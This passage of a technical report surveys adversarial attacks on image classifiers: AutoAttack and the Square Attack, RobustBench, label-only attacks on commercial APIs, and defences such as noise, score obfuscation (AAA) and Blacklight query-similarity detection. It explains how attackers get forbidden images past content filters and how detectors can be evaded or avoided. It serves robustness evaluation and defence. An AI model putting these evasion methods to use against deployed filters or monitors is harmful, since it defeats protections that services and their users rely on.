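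In the second row, the Square Attack shows that the cross-entropy attack failed, but not how badly. An evaluator with only those two attacks would have learned that 89.48% was wrong and might have settled on 35.82%, when the true figure was zero.

The Square Attack usually revealed when APGD with cross-entropy had greatly overestimated robustness. On nine of the CIFAR-10 models, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at least 10 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's four attacks combined. The Square Attack reduced accuracy further than APGD with cross-entropy on seven of these models, which would have alerted someone who relied on cross-entropy, but it would have given no warning on the other two. APGD with the DLR loss reduced accuracy further than the Square Attack on eight of the nine.

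The diverse ensemble is the clearest case against reading robustness into the Square Attack's failure. Gradient attacks broke the ensemble almost completely, but the Square Attack lowered its accuracy only from 93.44% to 88.55%. (Croce and Hein put the Square Attack's largest shortfall against the best attack at 70 points, which leaves out this model from their appendix. Here it is more than 88.)

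#### The case that only the Square Attack exposed

The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the network's output jumps and its gradient poorly predicts the effect of a slightly larger change. FAB found no errors, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images. The Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, about 12 percentage points lower than the best gradient attack did.

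Even that figure was far too high. With ten restarts of 10,000 queries each, instead of one run of 5,000, the Square Attack reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. AutoAttack had disproved the claim of 52.4%, but its fixed query limit was too low to reveal the full error.

#### A proof and an attack that nearly meet

The last row of the table is unusual because the MNIST network also has a mathematical guarantee. Its robust accuracy is provably at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack shows that it is at most 93.96%. The gap of 0.64 points corresponds to 64 of the 10,000 test images. Without the Square Attack, the best single attack would have given an upper bound of 94.88%, making the gap more than twice as wide. Few networks allow this kind of check, which shows that AutoAttack missed very few vulnerable images here.

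#### Defences that behave randomly

Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack for defences whose output changes from run to run. APGD averages 20 gradients at each step. The Square Attack accepts a change only if it lowers the average loss over 20 forward passes, and it stops after trying 1,000 changes because testing each one takes 20 times as many passes. They left out FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the boundary that a little randomness undoes them.

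The adapted suite lowered the reported accuracy in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven. The Square Attack contributed little. On one model with 90.99% accuracy on unaltered images, it reduced accuracy only to 79.32%, while APGD with cross-entropy reduced it to 11.69%. Yet the Square Attack had succeeded where PGD failed against Post-averaging, which also relies on randomness. An evaluator can't tell from the type of defence alone which attack will work.

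### RobustBench

Published defences are hard to compare when each paper uses its own attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced public leaderboards that rank models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The main ones use $L_\infty$ limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet. The organisers run the evaluation independently of each model's creators.

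They accept only models on which they expect the standard attacks to work. A model must meet three conditions:

- Its gradients must generally not be zero, which excludes defences that round or quantise the input.
- It must give the same output every time it receives the same input.
- It must not run an optimisation procedure while classifying an image.

These conditions roughly exclude the shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients that Athalye and colleagues described. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, but they consider a reliable figure more important than accepting every defence.

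The k-winners-take-all model met all three conditions and still got too high a score. When the organisers reran the Square Attack on it with 30 restarts, its robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Carlini and colleagues had listed a black-box attack beating white-box ones as a sign of an inflated result, so the organisers built that check into AutoAttack. It now prints a warning if the Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks, which is more than 20 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

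In 2021, k-winners-take-all was the only entry with this warning. The check can't detect a defence that defeats both gradient attacks and the Square Attack, since neither would then do better than the other.

#### The leading models

The table shows the most robust model on each leaderboard in July 2026, as listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The last column shows the highest accuracy of any ordinary classifier on the same images without an attack.

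| Images and limit | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues to 44.04%, while the leading model in 2021 kept about 66.6% under attack. The current leader still fails on almost a quarter of the images at a limit of eight brightness levels. The newest model on the leaderboards dates from 2024, so more robust networks may exist that nobody has submitted.

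Under PGD at 8/255, the post-averaging defence had a measured robust accuracy of 76.1%, well above what the best ImageNet model now achieves at half that perturbation limit.

Robust models are less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 leader for $L_\infty$ is 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier, and the ImageNet leader is 12.2 points below. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture, the mean gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is more reliable because all 30 ImageNet models had an exact match, while more than half of the CIFAR-10 models had only an approximate one.

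All four leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies an already trained network by removing small deviations of its internal features from their mean. This step has zero gradient for those deviations, so an attack that accounts for it could plausibly lower these scores.

### Defences that need an attack of their own

A fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness that an attacker who studies the defence would find. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences recently published at leading conferences. The creators of these defences had already tried to follow the usual advice to adapt their attacks to the defence, but this had not been enough. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated and always need careful tuning to the defence.

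Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, call it a minimal test for new defences. RobustBench invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and its leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. A defence that fails AutoAttack has a valid counterexample against it for every image on which the attack succeeded, so the argument about adaptive attacks matters only for defences that pass.

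AutoAttack's robust accuracy figure is fairly reliable for a conventional adversarially trained network, but much less so for a defence with an unusual mechanism. In 2021 the top three CIFAR-10 entries were adversarially trained networks whose creators had added another attack, MultiTargeted, to AutoAttack. The extra attack lowered their robust accuracy by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.06 points. For k-winners-take-all, 30 restarts of an attack already in the suite lowered robust accuracy by 11.1 points. The small drops for the adversarially trained networks are limited evidence, because MultiTargeted is also a general-purpose gradient attack and would share many of AutoAttack's weaknesses.

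AutoAttack's popularity creates another problem. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data, which is informative only if the developer hasn't already used those data to make choices. AutoAttack is public and never changes, so developers can keep revising a defence until it passes. Even if nobody does this deliberately, if many groups try many ideas and publish the ones with the best AutoAttack scores, some of those scores will be high because the suite happens to miss the model's errors.

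Relying entirely on adaptive attacks takes an expert's time for every defence, though. An earlier site, RobustML, collected robustness claims and waited for other researchers to test them. According to Croce and colleagues, those tests came too rarely for the site to give an overview of the field. AutoAttack lets anyone reject a weak defence with little effort, which leaves experts fewer to examine.

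A sensible evaluator runs AutoAttack first and treats the resulting accuracy as an upper bound on robust accuracy. If the Square Attack beats the gradient attacks, the evaluator should give it more queries and restarts, and find out why the gradients failed. If it doesn't, the evaluator still needs an attack aimed at whatever the defence does differently. For a defence that RobustBench excludes, such as one with random outputs, the evaluation depends mostly on that attack. Defences for language models need different tests, because AutoAttack assumes numerical inputs, a distance limit and one correct label.

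## Hidden scores, query limits and monitoring in deployed services

The Square Attack compares class scores, so it can only run against a service that returns them. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues described three commercial products that gave their users different amounts of information:

| Product | What it returned |
|---|---|
| Clarifai's detector of "not safe for work" images | A probability for each image |
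| Google Cloud Vision | Scores for some of the most likely labels |
| Google Photos | Labels without scores |

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers will usually have access to scores, because users need them to judge how far to trust an answer. Google Photos is an exception, but the argument is plausible for many services.

### Partial and rounded scores

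Returning only the top few scores does little to stop an untargeted Square Attack. While the model still classifies the input correctly, the margin that the attack minimizes is the gap between the model's two highest scores, so an attacker can compute it from the top two probabilities. If the service returns only the top probability, the attacker can try to lower that instead, as SimBA does.

Targeted attacks suffer more, because the target class usually isn't in the returned list. Ilyas and colleagues got around this by starting from an image that already has the target label, such as a photograph of a dog when the target is "dog". Their attack then alternates between two steps:

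1. Move the image towards the original, as far as possible while the target stays in the list.
2. Raise the target's score, following a gradient estimated with NES.

At first every pixel value may differ from the original by up to 0.5, and the attack gradually tightens this limit to 0.05. (The published pseudocode subtracts the gradient of the target's probability, which would lower the score. It should add it.)

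The table shows their results on Inception v3 with random targets. They used 1,000 images, or 100 for the last row.

| What the attacker sees | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding every probability except the top one raised the median number of queries the attack needed about fourfold, and hiding that one too multiplied it by another 54. Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time, after a free allowance. At that price, the median attack would cost about $28 with all probabilities visible, $119 with only the top one and $6,480 with none.

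A service can also round its scores. If a two-class model reports probabilities to two decimal places, it reports 1.00 whenever the margin is above 5.3. A change that lowers the margin from 9 to 6 then leaves the reported score at 1.00, so the Square Attack discards it even though it helped. Rounding hides much less near the boundary, where a 0.01 step in probability corresponds to a change of only 0.04 in the margin. Rounding therefore mainly protects images on which the model is very confident. It should hinder NES more than the Square Attack, because NES compares scores after changes of only about 0.001 per pixel value.

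Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision. It had several thousand possible labels, which Google didn't list, and it returned a varying number of them with scores that seemed to be neither probabilities nor logits. The attack made it label a photograph of skiers "dog" with a score of 91%, although it still returned "snow" and "winter" as well. The limit on the change to each pixel was 0.1, twice as large as in the ImageNet experiments. The researchers gave no query count, so the test shows that such an attack was possible on a commercial system, but not that it could be done with few queries.

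### Attacks that need only the label

A small change to an image usually leaves its label the same, so labels alone rarely show whether the change helped. Ilyas and colleagues instead submitted 50 slightly noisy copies of each image and used the fraction that received the target label as the image's score. If 40 of the 50 do, the score is 0.8. Estimating one gradient takes 50 such scores, so it requires 2,500 queries instead of 50. This factor of 50 accounts for nearly all of the difference between the last two rows of the table.

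Other decision-based attacks start from an image that the model already gets wrong and bring it closer to the original. The first well-known one was the Boundary Attack, by Wieland Brendel and colleagues. It tries random steps towards the original and keeps those that preserve the wrong label, which takes it along the decision boundary. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) points out that the Boundary Attack wastes queries on steps it has to reject, and proposes estimating a direction instead. *PopSkipJump* (2021) describes the resulting attack, HopSkipJump, as a loop of three steps:

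1. Search along the line between the current image and the original, halving the interval each time, until the image lies almost on the boundary.
2. Submit small random changes $u_1, \dots, u_n$ around that point, and use the labels to estimate the direction at right angles to the boundary.
3. Step away from the boundary in that direction, into the region with the wrong label, and start again.

In its simplest form, the estimate in the second step is

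$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(x + u_i)\,u_i$$

where $\phi$ is 1 if the model gives the correct label and −1 if it doesn't. The sum points towards the correct class, so the attack steps the opposite way.

In the two-pixel classifier from the earlier sections, the original image is (0.5, 0.5) and the nearest misclassified point is 0.2 away in $L_2$ distance. Suppose HopSkipJump starts from (0, 0.7), which the model misclassifies. The first search along the line from there to the original image reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.38 from the original. If the estimated directions are accurate and each step has length 0.1, the next three rounds reduce the distance to 0.30, 0.25 and 0.22.

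Decision-based attacks start with an adversarial example and use queries to reduce its distance from the original input, so a query count means little without the distance reached. Chen and colleagues say these attacks usually need thousands of queries, compared with dozens for score-based ones. The Square Attack, which is score-based, needs only dozens for untargeted attacks when the perturbation limit is generous, but its targeted attacks on Inception v3 needed a median of 2,859.

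Some later attacks have narrowed the gap. *Back in Black* (Mahmood, Mahmood and colleagues, 2021), a survey of black-box attacks, reports that SurFree can find an adversarial example with 500 queries or fewer. Brunner (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, improved the Boundary Attack by favouring smooth patterns and directions suggested by a substitute model. In targeted attacks on Inception v3, the improved attack succeeded on 97% of images within 15,000 queries, with a median of 954. The Square Attack had no substitute model, so the two medians aren't directly comparable. But a service can't assume that hiding its scores will force attackers to make millions of queries.

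### Adding noise to the input

The Square Attack keeps a candidate only if its loss is lower than the recorded one. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) disrupt this comparison by adding random noise to every image before classifying it. Suppose the current best image has a true loss of 1.0, but the noise caused the attack to record 0.5. If a new square lowers the true loss to 0.8, its measured loss will probably still be above 0.5, and the attack will discard it.

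They prove that the noise reverses a comparison with probability at most

$$\frac{2 L \nu \sqrt{d}}{|h|}$$

where $\nu$ is the size of the noise, $d$ the number of pixel values, $L$ a limit on how fast the loss can change, and $h$ the true change in the loss. Qin and colleagues read this as showing that larger noise misleads the attacker more often. But an upper bound on the number of mistakes can't show that the attacker makes any. It can also exceed 1, which tells the defender nothing. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\nu = 0.02$, $L = 1$ and $h = 1$, it is 2.2.

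The evidence for the defence is therefore experimental. The table shows results for the Square Attack with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. The noise has size 0.02 in the rows marked "noise" and 0.05 in the other rows that use noise. The query counts include only successful attacks.

| Images and defence | Accuracy, unaltered images | Attacks that failed | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
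| CIFAR-10, none | 96.60% | 2% | 137 |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 93.60% | 11.6% | 762 |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning and larger noise | 92.40% | 37.8% | 1,207 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 89.48% | 49.9% | 1,135 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training and larger noise | 87.40% | 73.0% | 1,170 |
| ImageNet, none | 74.90% | 0% | 77 |
| ImageNet, noise | 73.00% | 10.1% | 82 |
| ImageNet, fine-tuning and larger noise | 71.15% | 14.6% | 1,010 |
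| ImageNet, adversarial training | 61.60% | 15.9% | 1,109 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training and larger noise | 58.15% | 38.6% | 1,306 |

On its own, the noise stopped only about a tenth of the attacks, and it lowered accuracy for ordinary users by two to three points. Training the model further on noisy images let the defender use more noise, but this helped much more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. The best results came from combining noise with adversarial training. Compared with adversarial training alone, this combination lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on ImageNet, although the paper's introduction says it maintains that accuracy.

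An attacker can average out noise by submitting the same image several times. In a separate test with a fixed total of 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers at a time cut the Square Attack's failure rate by more than half, from 30.1% to 12.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.3% to 17.1% on ImageNet. Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has only a limited effect. That holds for NES, which did worse with averaging on ImageNet, but not for the Square Attack.

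Randomness can hinder label-only attacks too. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Nguyen, Lao and colleagues add the noise to the network's inner layers instead, and report that this helps against both score-based and decision-based attacks with little loss of accuracy. Brunner tested a defence that randomly enlarges and shifts each image and averages the network's output over eight such copies. It cut the label-only attack's success rate from 97% to 53% and raised the median number of queries from 954 to 11,291, with no loss of accuracy but eight times the computation. Athalye and colleagues completely broke a similar defence with full access to the model, so this kind of randomness makes black-box attacks harder without removing the adversarial examples.

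### Scores that mislead the search

Chen and colleagues disrupt the same comparison without adding any randomness. Their defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), leaves the model alone and changes the scores it reports, so that progress towards an error looks like a setback. It divides the possible margins into intervals of width $\tau$ and reverses the order within each one. If $m$ is the true margin and $a$ the middle of its interval, the service aims to report

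$$m' = a - \alpha\,(m - a), \qquad a = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{m}{\tau} \right\rfloor + \frac{1}{2}\right)\tau$$

With their settings of $\tau = 6$ and $\alpha = 1$, the first interval runs from 0 to 6, with its middle at 3. A true margin of 5 is reported as 1, and a true margin of 4 is reported as 2. The Square Attack therefore discards a square that lowers the true margin from 5 to 4, because the reported margin rises, and keeps one that raises the true margin from 4 to 5. The search drifts towards a true margin just below 6, and from there it needs a single change big enough to take the margin below zero.

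The table compares accuracy after 2,500 queries of the Square Attack, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% | 0.09% | 77.11% | 9.25% |
| Random noise | 91.05% | 49.15% | 75.32% | 50.54% |
| Adversarial training | 87.02% | 67.44% | 66.30% | 51.11% |
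| AAA | 94.84% | 80.59% | 77.17% | 62.51% |

AAA did best in every column. It added only about 0.15 milliseconds per image because it adjusts a few scores rather than the network.

The effect on ordinary users is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues include a second term that keeps the reported confidence close to a corrected estimate, and the average gap between reported confidence and the model's actual accuracy fell from 3.52% to 2.46% on CIFAR-10. But this measure averages over groups of images. On a single image, the defence may have to compromise between misleading attackers and informing users, because both receive the same numbers. For example, if the reported margin is 1, the top class can't have a reported probability above 73%, however sure the model is.

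AAA is also weaker against an attacker who knows about it. After 100 queries, accuracy was 81.36% under the ordinary Square Attack and 57.31% under a version that searched in the opposite direction. A smoother variant of the defence kept accuracy at 76.41% against the reversed attack. This is encouraging, but the test covered only 100 queries and two simple adaptations. Chen and colleagues add that real attackers wouldn't know which defence they faced, but under Kerckhoffs' principle a defence shouldn't rely on attackers' ignorance of it. QueryNet, an attack that trains its own copies of the model from the scores, reduced accuracy to 49.63% within 2,500 queries. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) proposes a defence specifically against adaptive score-based attacks.

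AAA hardly moves the decision boundary, so it doesn't protect against label-only or transfer attacks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this but dismiss these attacks as infeasible or inefficient in practice. For label-only attacks, that is hard to accept given Brunner's median of 954 queries. Chen and colleagues also warn that AutoAttack would overstate the robustness of a model with AAA, because the defence obscures the scores without removing any adversarial examples.

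### Matching similar queries

Each candidate in the Square Attack's loop differs from the current best image by one square, so the service receives a long series of nearly identical images. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) uses this similarity to detect attacks. It rejects the queries it detects instead of changing the answers.

Comparing whole images would be too slow. Li and colleagues found that checking one ImageNet query against a million earlier ones took 23 minutes. Blacklight therefore reduces each image to a short fingerprint:

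1. Round the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Write them out as one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for MNIST and ImageNet).
3. Turn each run into a number with a one-way hash function and a secret value, so that outsiders can't predict the result.
4. Keep the 50 highest numbers, and flag the image if too many of them match an earlier fingerprint.

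Blacklight detects attacks by hashing overlapping runs of pixel values in each query and looking for matches with earlier queries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs. Blacklight detected all five attacks it was tested on, including NES, the Parsimonious attack, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. Most took two to six queries to detect, and the Boundary Attack took fewer than 40 on average. When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded, even if the attacker switched accounts. An earlier detector by Steven Chen, Carlini and Wagner flagged less than 2% of the attack queries, and 78 to 100% of attacks succeeded against it.

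Li and colleagues also simulated attackers who somehow received an exact gradient with each query. Blacklight detected all the attackers who used C&W and 81% of those who used PGD.

The Square Attack wasn't among the five, but its queries should be easy to match. A square of side 7 on a CIFAR-10 image affects at most about 550 of the 3,053 runs, so around 40 of the 50 numbers in the fingerprint should stay the same. One of Li and colleagues' analyses flags an image when more than 25 match. But comparing queries can't catch an attack that succeeds on its first query, and the Square Attack's starting stripes alone often fool an undefended network.

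Blacklight doesn't change the model, so it doesn't reduce accuracy on the images it accepts. But it can reject similar images that people send for innocent reasons. Li and colleagues assume that ordinary queries are rarely alike, and they measured how far apart such queries are using random pairs of ImageNet pictures. Video frames, bursts of photographs and repeated uploads resemble one another far more. The service also has to store a fingerprint of every query, and Li and colleagues suggest clearing these fingerprints every day or two.

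Researchers have since defeated stateful detection, as this approach is called, with attacks adapted to it.

### Counting flagged queries

So far, this report has counted all queries equally. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue that flagged queries should be counted separately when the target is a service that looks for harmful content. If someone wants to get a forbidden image past a filter, each version that the filter still recognises may lead to slower service or a suspended account, while a version that passes has no such consequence. The paper reports that existing decision-based attacks make a great many flagged queries. It introduces attacks that make between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer, although some of these need far more queries in total.

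The Square Attack does poorly on this measure. It stops at the first misclassified image, so such a filter flags every query before the last one. The attack averages 197 queries in untargeted attacks on Inception v3, of which an average of 196 would be flagged. A decision-based attack moves back and forth across the boundary, so only some of its queries are flagged. An attack that needs fewer queries can therefore still be easier to notice.

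Counting only the flagged queries goes too far the other way. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that attacks designed to avoid flags can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. If $n_f$ and $n_u$ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged queries, and $c_f$ and $c_u$ their prices, the total cost is

$$c_f\,n_f + c_u\,n_u$$

At Clarifai's 2018 price, an attacker who made 2 million unflagged queries and 100 flagged ones would pay $4,800 for the unflagged queries. The flagged queries would make up most of the total cost only if each one cost the attacker more than $48.

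How an attack's queries should be counted depends on how the service reacts to them. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender, who can then limit or block the account or have a person review it. For a service with no such monitoring, the total number of queries is still a reasonable measure.

### Attacks on commercial services

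Researchers have repeatedly shown that black-box attacks work on real products. Before the Google Cloud Vision test, Papernot and others had used substitute models to attack services from Google, Amazon and MetaMind. Brunner later applied the label-only attack to image recognition from Microsoft, Amazon, Clarifai and Google, and made pedestrians disappear from the results. Anyone with an account on these services could have done the same.

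All of these were demonstrations by researchers, so they are little evidence of how often anyone else uses query attacks. The newest papers discussed here don't settle the question either. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) proposes a cheaper kind of attack and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) proposes a defence, but neither is meant to document real incidents. Successful attacks may also leave few public traces, because a service that doesn't compare the queries it receives could easily mistake an attack for ordinary traffic.
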